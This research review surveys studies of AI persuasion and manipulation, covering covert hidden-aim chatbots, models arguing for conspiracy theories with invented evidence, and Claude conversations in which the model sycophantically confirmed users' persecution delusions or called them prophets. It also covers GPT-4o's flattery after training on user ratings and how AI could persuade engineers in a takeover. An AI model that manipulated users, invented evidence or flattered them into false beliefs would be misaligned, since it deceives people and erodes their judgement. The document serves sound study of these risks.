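Governments that run secret propaganda campaigns in other countries have fewer scruples than a congressional candidate, and they have used ChatGPT. OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on operations from Russia, China and Iran. None of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Tadepalli says many of the operations used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

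That report describes operations that used models from 2024 or earlier, well before the ones that beat champion debaters. It also covers only operations that OpenAI discovered. A successful campaign might have gone unnoticed, or run on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use without OpenAI seeing it. The report is therefore good evidence that AI did not automatically make propaganda effective, but much weaker evidence that no AI-run operation has worked since.

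### Is attention the bottleneck?

Simon explains the gap between the trials and the campaigns by arguing that persuading someone is easier than getting their attention, and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have already agreed to listen and tend to trust the AI. A canvasser first has to get people to listen. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) make the related criticism that research on AI persuasion mostly forces people to see the message and leaves out whether they consider it legitimate for a campaign to use AI on them.

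Limited attention reduces AI's advantage without necessarily removing it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and estimates the costs of both. Simon reports its estimates as $48 to $75 per voter persuaded with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. A campaign with $1 million could then persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 people instead of 10,000, which is a useful gain but far from an ability to persuade anyone of anything.

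Tadepalli's boldest evidence is the election result. If AI messaging had changed many minds, he argues, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, since they did most of the AI advertising. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This argument can rule out a very large effect, but not a small or moderate one. Polls miss for many reasons, such as misjudging who will turn out. If AI advertising gained Republicans half a point while everything else cost them four and a half points against the polls, the polls would still have missed by four points. And if AI changed voters' minds in August, the October polls would already have included that change, so it wouldn't appear as a polling error. Because an election has no control group, measuring AI's effect would take an experiment, such as a campaign sending its chatbot's messages to randomly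 chosen districts and comparing their votes with those elsewhere.

The attention argument applies best to outsiders who interrupt people. A company that runs a popular assistant already has its users' attention. The covert group in the basic income experiment had 92,308 conversations with the chatbot, but few of them were relevant. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, about six weeks before the vote. Only 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 25 conversations (0.01%) asked for a voting recommendation. The midterms came up in 0.74% of conversations on the researchers' own platform. These shares could rise as people get used to asking AI for political advice.

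Neither shortage would do much to prevent an AI system from taking over by persuasion, because an engineer who works with one all day already gives it her attention. The midterms are therefore reassuring about mass opinion but not about the risk of such a takeover.

### What the experiment left untested

Basic income was expected to be an easy subject on which to change minds, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on issues where people have already taken sides. But the largest effects may be outside politics. People ask assistants about purchases, illnesses and quarrels far more often than about elections, so an assistant with a hidden aim in one of those areas would have many more chances to pursue it. It could also argue at length, because the user would have asked for advice on that subject.

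A determined company might also go further than the researchers, who changed only the chatbot's written instructions and did not train the models to be more persuasive or feed them slanted sources. The participants had agreed to a study in which they might see persuasive material, which may have made them more wary.

People had used the chatbot for only four weeks when the covert arguments began, and their trust in it was still moderate, at 3.42 out of 5, up from 3.27. The covert effect was 0.060 SD among those who trusted the chatbot and 0.021 SD among those who didn't, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. Someone who has confided in an AI companion every evening for two years might respond quite differently to its opinions.

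The experiment's biggest gap is that Velez and colleagues measured people's opinions of basic income but not how they formed them. A user could finish the eight weeks with the same opinion but be quicker to accept what the chatbot told her, or less inclined to look things up. She would count as unpersuaded, even though these changes would matter more to her autonomy than changing her mind about basic income.

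## Experiments on manipulation and false belief

The basic income chatbot had few chances to pursue its hidden aim. By contrast, participants in the nine experiments that Akbulut and colleagues ran in Britain, the United States and India had at least five exchanges with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers measured whether the model changed people's minds and how often it used manipulative tactics to try to do so.

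They randomly assigned participants to three groups of similar size. The manipulation group talked to a model that had a covert goal, such as steering participants towards a risky investment, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. The hidden-aim group talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but no instructions to use those tactics, and had instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The card group read cards that argued for one side.

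In the policy experiments, participants considered questions such as whether American police should use live facial recognition in public, then could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they split an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, then could ask to see an adviser and stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, and could ask for a consultation or give up some of their bonus for a trial pack. Participants learned only at the end that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were invented.

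The table shows the share of people in each group, with the three countries combined. "Changed sides" covers people who began on the opposite side from the model or cards. "Became more certain" covers people who began neutral or on the same side and then moved at least half the remaining distance towards that side.

| Outcome | Manipulation group | Hidden-aim group | Card group |
|---|---|---|---|
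| **Policy:** changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Became more certain | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Gave up bonus money | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| **Finance:** changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Became more certain | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Asked to see an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Staked bonus money | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| **Health:** changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
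| Became more certain | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Asked to see an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Gave up bonus money | 11% | 10% | 10% |

AI's advantage over the cards was largest in finance, where it changed beliefs far more and raised the share of people who staked their bonus by 8 to 10 percentage points. In policy, it changed beliefs and gained some signatures, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. In health, it had no detectable effect on commitments or money. On health, the model with only a hidden aim was also worse than the cards at making people more certain, and participants found it repetitive and unhelpful. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's built-in caution about the subject may have made it less engaging.

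The ranking of subjects partly reflects how good the cards were. Among people who already leaned toward the position the model argued for, AI made a larger share more certain in health than in finance. AI still looks most effective in finance on this measure because the finance cards it was compared with were so weak. Those cards were written as analysts' opinions, whereas the health cards looked like reviews from ordinary users.

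Results also varied by country, with Indian participants differing from British and American ones on 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to sign, pay or seek advice on policy and health, even though fewer of them became more certain of their views. Americans were more likely than Britons to become more certain about policy and to donate. But these comparisons pool the AI groups with the card group, so they show how people in each country respond to one-sided information in general, not whether AI manipulates people more easily in one country than in another.

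### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish how often a model tries to manipulate people (its propensity) from how often people change their beliefs or behaviour (its efficacy). To measure propensity, they had another AI model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, blaming outsiders and making people doubt their own perception. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of messages from the model with manipulative instructions and in 8.8% of messages from the model with only a hidden aim. These rates are approximate because the AI judge was about 95% accurate on clear cases but matched human raters on only 57% of harder ones.

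The instructions more than tripled the use of manipulative tactics but made no detectable difference to any of the four policy outcomes. In the other two subjects, the manipulation group moved further on three of the eight measures: both health beliefs and certainty about investments. Because the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, it is unclear whether the tactics caused these differences. The results show that the frequency of manipulation is an unreliable guide to its success, but not that tactics never help.

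Some tactics may backfire. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while blaming outsiders and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with more change in belief. These are only correlations, and the model may have tried guilt mainly on people who were already resisting. Casting doubt on other sources would be the most worrying tactic if it works, because it discourages people from checking what the AI tells them.

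A smaller trial found the same pattern. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to make imaginary decisions about purchases or personal conflicts. In the personal conflicts, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with a neutral assistant, 42.3% with an assistant that had a hidden aim, and 41.5% with one that also had a set of psychological tactics. In the purchasing decisions, 28.9% of people whose assistant had the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose assistant had only the hidden aim. The tactics seem to have made the assistant's motives easier to notice without making it more effective.

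An AI with a hidden aim can influence people just by choosing what to mention. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a shopping assistant instructed to promote sponsored products and hide that it was doing so. People chose a sponsored product 40.7% of the time, about twice as often as when the products were only placed prominently. An assistant free to persuade openly reached about 61%, so hiding the promotion made it less effective. The assistants often succeeded by describing the alternatives with less enthusiasm, and people were influenced much more often than they noticed.

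### What a developer should test before release

Developers can easily count a model's manipulative tactics by running thousands of conversations with simulated users. Measuring whether the model succeeds in manipulating people requires real participants, ideally for each subject and country where people will use it. Developers cannot rely on the easier test alone, because the number of tactics does not reliably predict success. A model that rarely frightens or shames anyone might pass that test and still be very good at steering people.

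Tests with simulated users can also overstate how often a model uses manipulative tactics. In Akbulut and colleagues' simulated conversations, tactics appeared in 64.5% of messages when the model had manipulative instructions and 22.3% when it had only a hidden aim, more than twice the rates with real people. The researchers think the simulated participants behaved differently from real ones. A developer might still rank two models correctly using simulated conversations, but it shouldn't treat the rates as forecasts for real users.

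Propensity matters even when efficacy is low, because a failed attempt to manipulate someone is still an attempt to get around her reasoning. Efficacy shows how much damage a model could do if it had a harmful aim. Google DeepMind bases its manipulation tests of new models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on this work. The company cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

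Developers can also test whether a model agrees to manipulate people at all. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2026) examined whether recent models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation when asked. GPT and Claude models almost never complied on the most extreme topics, whereas Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. Refusal is a good defence against malicious users, but it may do little against a misaligned model, which would pursue its own aim without being asked.

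### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories provide a clearer test of whether an AI has left someone worse informed than supplement choices do, because choosing a supplement is partly a matter of taste. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory for about five to ten minutes. In the first three experiments, fact-checking software classified 91% of the chosen theories as false.

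In most of these experiments the instructions allowed the models to invent evidence. The exception was a version of GPT-4o that had to use accurate and truthful arguments.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
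| GPT-4o, accuracy required | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Models that were allowed to lie were not consistently more persuasive when arguing for the truth. GPT-4o was about equally persuasive when promoting conspiracy theories and when rebutting them, and its standard safeguards made almost no difference. Among the newer models, Claude was more persuasive when promoting a conspiracy theory and Gemini when rebutting one. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to mislead and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points among the people whose belief it was supposed to raise.

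Claude made far fewer false claims than Gemini or Grok but raised belief in conspiracies at least as much. Three models are too few to establish a rule, and Gemini's average is lower partly because it didn't always comply. Still, as in the DeepMind result, the model with the most blatant misconduct was not the most effective.

Arguing for the truth did have two advantages over misleading people. When GPT-4o ran without safeguards, 16% of people who heard arguments against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The truth was therefore more likely to change people's minds decisively, while misleading arguments more often left them thinking that the theory might be true. People were also reluctant to promote a theory after hearing arguments for it. After conversations with the four newer models, the share willing to post in favour of their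 theory fell by about 24 percentage points if the AI had argued against it. When Claude or Grok argued for it, the share rose by only about 9 points, which could be chance. Participants wrote mock posts and said whether they would share them, so their real behaviour might differ.

Requiring the model to be accurate cut the effect of promoting a conspiracy by almost two-thirds and left the effect of rebutting one nearly unchanged. In about 15% of conversations, the model gave up promoting the theory, often because the facts it presented were evidence against it. When it kept promoting the theory, it had 64% of the standard model's effect. It could still mislead by leaving out context or placing true facts side by side to suggest a false conclusion, a practice called paltering. Checking each claim would not catch this, so a developer would also have to check whether the overall argument was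 fair.

### Whether a model manipulates without instructions

Slow erosion through manipulation would require assistants to manipulate people in ordinary use. None of the three groups in the DeepMind experiments tested this, because the researchers gave both versions of the model a goal. The closest evidence comes from simulated conversations in which Gemini's only instruction was to help the user reach a decision. Manipulative tactics appeared in 1.9% of its messages. At that rate, someone who received 20 messages a day would encounter about 140 manipulative ones a year. The true number could be much lower, because the conversations were about political topics and some of the flagged messages may not have been manipulative.

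*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examined five models in simulated everyday conversations and found some form of persuasion in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. Its list of 40 techniques includes encouragement and logical argument, which was the most common, so the high count is not in itself alarming. Threats never appeared, and time pressure was rare or absent. About a fifth of ordinary replies invited the user to reflect, but this fell to 4% when the models had instructions to be persuasive. Giving a model an aim seems to change how it treats people, even when its arguments still look reasonable.

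However, a model can change people's beliefs without aiming to. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points when it gave people facts and counterarguments but had no instruction to persuade them. This was about as large as the reduction from an AI that was trying to persuade. An assistant could presumably spread its honest mistakes in the same way. This would misinform people, but it is better described as error than as manipulation.

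Manipulation would most realistically contribute to slow erosion if a company gave its assistant a hidden aim. People in the hidden-aim group resemble customers of a business that secretly tells its assistant to favour certain products, and their results suggest that such a business could succeed without guilt trips or lies. People in the manipulation group seem more like victims of a fraudster who uses a model to manipulate them.

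To take over, a model would have to be good at manipulating people in pursuit of its own aim. The hidden-aim group comes closest to this too, because the model had to work out for itself how to pursue its goal. On policy questions, 46% of those who initially disagreed with the model changed sides, 15 percentage points more than with the cards. That advantage might shrink among engineers guarding an AI system, who would have far more at stake than these participants. The experiments also did not test whether a model would develop an aim of its own, which is the more disputed part of the argument that a takeover could happen.

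### When corrections help

After an AI had promoted a conspiracy theory to participants, the researchers told them it might have been misleading, and a new AI conversation rebutted its false claims. In the experiment without safeguards, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. With standard GPT-4o, it ended 3.2 points below that level. False beliefs from a single conversation therefore seem easy to correct, at least when the correction comes within minutes and under ideal conditions. The second AI had the full transcript and information about the first AI's goal, and participants knew they had probably heard false claims.

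*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI adviser. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to follow an accurate adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. People seldom get such feedback in ordinary life. When participants never learned the answers, the wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the accurate one. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion.

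This matters for slow erosion because many everyday questions have no answer that people can check. People may find out within a week that they bought the wrong laptop, but they may never learn how a friendship would have turned out if they hadn't followed bad advice. Most of the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured faded within months, but daily advice could keep renewing it.

Corrections may also fade. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested AI conversations within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. The conversations reduced belief in new conspiracy theories by about 7 points. Another attack followed each event. People corrected after the Trump shooting were less inclined to suspect a cover-up of the next attack. The correction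 after Kirk's death had no detectable effect on beliefs about the later attack, though general belief in conspiracies was about 3 points lower a month later.

The reversibility of false beliefs is therefore moderately good evidence that isolated falsehoods won't cause lasting harm if someone can check them. It is much weaker evidence against slow erosion of autonomy through daily advice that nobody checks. It offers even less protection against a takeover, because an engineer who has given an AI access to the outside world might change her mind an hour later and be unable to take the access back.

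## What 1.5 million Claude conversations show about users giving up judgement

People often ask assistants for advice that nobody will check, and trials lasting a few minutes can't show how often this goes wrong. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million individual conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for signs that the user's judgement was at risk. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*, which is about a much larger problem, a whole society losing its influence.

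### Beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort her beliefs by leading her to think the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. Or she might know about the species, but the assistant might pressure her, without her noticing, into adopting its value judgement that economic needs come first. Or she might have accurate beliefs and want to protect the forest, but be short of time and ask the assistant to write her public comment. If the comment misstates her position, the action she delegated doesn't express her values.

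A lot of reliance on AI falls outside this definition, because neither deferring to someone nor losing a skill is disempowering in itself. A driver who uses GPS and can't navigate by the stars has lost nothing she needs to live by her values. The definition concerns what happens to people, not what they can still do, so the woman who sent a bad comment counts as disempowered even though she could write a good one tomorrow. The study therefore can't test Krook's prediction that people will lose the ability to decide for themselves.

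Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone deeply values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this potential to seeing a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about her health. That creates potential for harm, but whether harm follows depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's interests. The researchers counted disempowerment as actual only if the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user regretting a message she had sent or acting on a false belief.

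### How AI models rated the conversations

The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, no researcher read them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded those with almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the sample. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each of the three forms of disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, letting a wrong statistic pass would be mild, and confirming a delusion would be severe. If the potential was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs of actual disempowerment. Models then summarised the behaviour and grouped similar cases, and the researchers worked from these summaries.

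To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 other conversations on seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second measure is lenient, because there are only four levels and a severe case rated as moderate would count as a success. In a separate check, the first screening step wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations that had moderate or severe potential.

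### How common it was

The table combines the rates in the paper with those in a summary that Anthropic published alongside it.

| | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 0.048% |
| Borrowed value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Outsourced actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

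Signs of actual disempowerment appeared in about 720 conversations for beliefs (0.048% of the sample) and about 270 for actions (0.018%). That is roughly one in ten of the 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and one in fifty of the 13,172 with that potential for actions. Sharma and colleagues think the true numbers are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude, and someone with a false belief usually doesn't know that it is false. The lack of actual cases for value judgements is very weak evidence that there were none, because the researchers had no confirmed example to test that part of their method on.

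The rates also differ widely between topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all use. If the risk were the same for everyone, a person who discussed her relationships with Claude twice a week would have about eight such conversations a year, but in practice some people probably have far more and most have fewer.

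Rare events become numerous when many people use a product. If a chatbot behaved as Claude did and had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort users' beliefs, and about 48,000 would contain signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief. These are conversations, not people, so one user in a long crisis might account for dozens of them.

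Small rating errors could greatly change the severe rates. The 0.076% rate is about 1,140 conversations. If Opus had wrongly rated 1% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe, it would have produced about 1,100 false cases. A check on 50 conversations is far too small to rule out an error of that size. The summaries describe behaviour so extreme that it's hard to believe most of these cases were mistakes, although a model wrote the summaries too. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise, and they are most safely read as "around one in a thousand".

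### Persecution stories and borrowed love letters

In some of the worst conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were victims of an organised conspiracy. It treated technical glitches and coincidences at work as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". When users asked whether they were crazy, Claude reassured them, and they came back with a larger theory involving relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies. In other such conversations, Claude told people they really were prophets or divine beings.

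Claude rarely invented the false belief. The most common problem was sycophantic agreement with something the user had already suggested. The second most common was false precision, such as giving the percentage chance that a man who used a certain emoji was in love. The most common subject was what other people were thinking or feeling. Most of these conversations grew more distorted as they went on, with each side building on what the other had said.

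In conversations about value judgements, users asked Claude questions like "am I wrong?" and it gave verdicts, often calling a partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic". These conversations tended to stay at the same level instead of escalating. Users almost always asked for the verdict and seldom disputed it.

A confident verdict can still be correct, however. A woman who describes how her husband treats her may be describing real abuse, and she might be safer if Claude calls it that. Neither Claude nor the model that rated its answers had the husband's side. The ratings are therefore better evidence that Claude was overconfident than that its users came to believe something false.

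When users outsourced actions to Claude, they most often asked for messages to partners, family members and people they were dating. Claude wrote the messages in full, including emojis, and sometimes told users to wait three or four hours before sending them. Users replied "perfect", sent the text as written, and returned for the next one. Some then regretted it, saying "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The quarrels and break-ups that followed gave them a reason to doubt the advice.

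People who had taken on false beliefs were much less likely to have doubts. Some cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most went on believing. This is some evidence that slow erosion could go unnoticed.

The category of outsourced actions also includes cases that have little to do with lost autonomy. In one group of about 50 conversations, people asked for finished news articles, mostly on military and political subjects, that would get past AI detectors. The articles may have misled readers, but the people who asked for them seem to have got what they wanted.

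### The four factors

Sharma and colleagues also rated four conditions that they expected to make disempowerment more likely. The most common was vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis or a recent bereavement, which was severe in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe attachment, in which a user might treat Claude as a spouse, appeared in 1 in 1,200. Severe dependence appeared in 1 in 2,500, and included users who asked whether to shower or eat first. Severe cases of users treating Claude as an authority over them appeared in about 1 in 3,900, and some of these users called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

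As each factor became more severe, both the potential for disempowerment and the signs of actual disempowerment generally became more common. Part of this pattern may come from the rating method. The same model judged everything from the same transcript, and the criteria overlap, so a user who said "I can't think for myself" could score highly for dependence and for outsourced actions at once. It's also unclear from the pattern whether people hand over decisions because they are dependent or become dependent by handing over decisions.

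In most conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the user still had some support from other people, but in about a quarter that support had collapsed. Claude may have provided support that some of these users lacked and replaced friends for others, but it's impossible to tell which from a single transcript.

The figures for authority are the least reliable because they include a sizeable number of conversations in which the roles were reversed and the user had told Claude to address them as "Master". The real cases are somewhat relevant to takeover, since an AI looking for an accomplice might approach people who already obeyed it, and a few such people clearly exist. But they are members of the public, often in distress, and there is no evidence that engineers with access to an AI company's systems behave this way.

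### How approval could produce more of the same

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. About 80% had a thumbs up. The share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, for each of the three forms. It was below average when a user had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret, but was still above average when a user had adopted a false belief.

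This could create a feedback loop. A man asks whether his girlfriend is manipulating him, Claude agrees that she is, and he gives the answer a thumbs up. If the developer trains its next model on such ratings, that model will agree a little more readily. More people then get the answer they hoped for, rate it highly and return with similar questions. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the ratings won't correct it as long as users are pleased with their false beliefs. *Position* (2026) describes how a model trained this way can fail to distinguish emotional support from endorsing a person's beliefs.

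The evidence for the first part of the loop is suggestive but incomplete. People rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a franker answer. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The topic of conversation is less likely to explain the pattern, which was consistent across topics.

Two reports give more direct evidence that training on approval can make a model worse. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that training on feedback from simulated users produced harmful behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes something similar in a real product. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, using a new training reward based partly on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The updated model flattered people,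 fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Some expert testers had felt that something was wrong with it, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI released it. It began withdrawing the update three days later. Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, it could say only that the ratings probably made the problem worse.

Companies often train AI models using scores from a preference model, which predicts how good people would judge an answer to be, rather than raw ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, would drive the loop. They wrote 3,600 imaginary conversations, kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then picked the highest-scoring answer from a small batch and repeated this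 with increasingly large batches. If the preference model had favoured disempowering answers, their share of the chosen answers would have risen as the batches grew.

The share hardly changed, so the preference model was neither driving the loop nor counteracting it. In one of the imaginary conversations, a tired and hungry user with a report due asks the assistant to decide what to do next. A reply that ordered the user to eat and then work for 45 minutes scored 0.84, while one that gave much the same advice but left the decision to the user scored −0.14. The researchers counted the first reply as disempowering, but many people would call it helpful. This suggests that the label covers some harmless answers, and that training an assistant against every answer with that label might make it irritating.

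Developers can also train against sycophancy directly. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of conversations in the spring of 2026 were requests for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic then trained new models on invented conversations in which users pushed back in the same ways. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as the model before it. The company can't be sure how much of this came from the new training, but the loop evidently isn't inevitable.

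Reducing sycophancy would still leave part of the problem. Anthropic notes that users often gave up their judgement willingly and Claude went along with it. This can happen without any flattery, for example when a person has an assistant write every message she sends to her mother.

### A rising trend with no clear cause

In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The sharpest increase came around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the increase to these models, because it built up over several months and a change of model would have caused a more sudden jump. Signs of actual disempowerment also rose that summer but had fallen again by the end of the period.

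People were discussing personal subjects more often, which explains some of the increase but not all of it, since the rates also rose within the riskiest subjects. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings.

Better models could also have produced the increase without any change in how Claude treated people. Suppose 100 people rate their conversations, 30 of them to complain about broken code, and four of the 100 conversations are disempowering. If the next model writes better code and only ten people complain about it, there are still four disempowering conversations but only 80 rated ones, so the rate rises from 4% to 5%. This may well have happened, because conversations about software became a smaller share of rated conversations.

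Sharma and colleagues also found that disempowerment was more common in months when certain subjects were more popular. For mental health the correlation was 0.92, close to the maximum of 1. Any two things that rise over the same 14 months will be correlated, so this adds little to the case for a feedback loop in which disempowering answers attract users. The increase in disempowerment is a good reason to keep measuring, but it is weak evidence that Claude was making people less able to judge for themselves.

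### Other assistants and human advisers

A study of separate conversations can't detect effects that build up over time, but Sharma and colleagues argue that disempowerment compounds. For example, a woman who leaves her husband because of a false belief will make her next decisions in circumstances that the belief created. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that an adviser gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it. If so, a developer could test single answers before release, find them harmless, and miss the influence that the assistant gains later. Both arguments are plausible, but testing them would require following the same people for months.

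Other assistants may also behave differently. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested how ChatGPT models respond to delusional users. Raters saw GPT-4o claim to be conscious and reinforce delusions, while GPT-5 often challenged delusions. Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions so that other companies could run the same analysis.

All the ratings came from Claude models judging other Claude models, and the judges might miss the kind of flattery they produce themselves. Outside researchers have since had some access to Anthropic's data, and in August 2026 Anthropic reported that a Stanford team had used its privacy tool to study conversations from that spring. In more than half, people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. But people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and they usually adapted what Claude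 wrote. Most users therefore seem to stay in charge, which fits with severe cases being rare.

The most important missing comparison is with human advice. Friends also hear one side of a quarrel, take that side and call the absent partner toxic. Claude's 8% would be an improvement if friends do this in 20% of such conversations and a serious problem if they do it in 2%, but nobody has rated conversations between friends in the same way. Anthropic's study of personal guidance found that 22% of people mentioned also seeking support elsewhere, but Anthropic could not tell whom the rest would have asked without Claude. Some users said they turned to it because they couldn't find or afford a professional. They might otherwise have had no advice at all, so comparing Claude with a good therapist would exaggerate what they lost.

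## Trials of dependence, flattery and loss of skill

A transcript can't show what a user would have been like without the assistant. Trials that follow people for weeks come closer, because they randomly assign people to different chatbots. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report one of the largest, a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT.

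### Heavier use and loneliness

The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked people to talk to ChatGPT for about five minutes a day for a month. They randomly assigned each person to discuss personal subjects, non-personal subjects or anything they liked, and to either type or speak. These assignments made no significant difference to how lonely people were, how much they saw others or how emotionally dependent on the chatbot they became. But people who chose to spend longer with it tended to be lonelier and more dependent at the end of the month.

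That link doesn't show that heavy use made anyone lonely, because people chose how much to use the chatbot. Suppose a woman's closest friend moves away in the second week. She feels lonelier and has more free evenings to chat. Her use and her loneliness would rise together even if the chatbot had no effect on her, or made her slightly less lonely than she would have been without it. Adjusting for her answers on the first day can't fix this, because her friend hadn't left yet.

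The random assignments avoid this problem but address a narrower question. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) points out that everyone in the trial used ChatGPT. The trial therefore can't show whether a month with a chatbot is better or worse than a month without one.

Following people for longer can at least show which change comes first. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a study in which Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed the same people repeatedly over a year. PsyPost reports that people who felt more isolated in one survey used chatbots more for company four months later, and that people who used chatbots more for company felt more isolated in the next survey. Loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. But a worsening illness could also produce this pattern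 if it first made someone feel isolated, then led them to chatbots, and continued to isolate them.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the ChatGPT trial, found a shift in preference that loneliness scores would not measure. At the start and end of the trial, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a person or an AI. Among those assigned to personal conversations, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. The corresponding changes in the open-ended group were 5.4% and 9.5%, and the non-personal group hardly changed.

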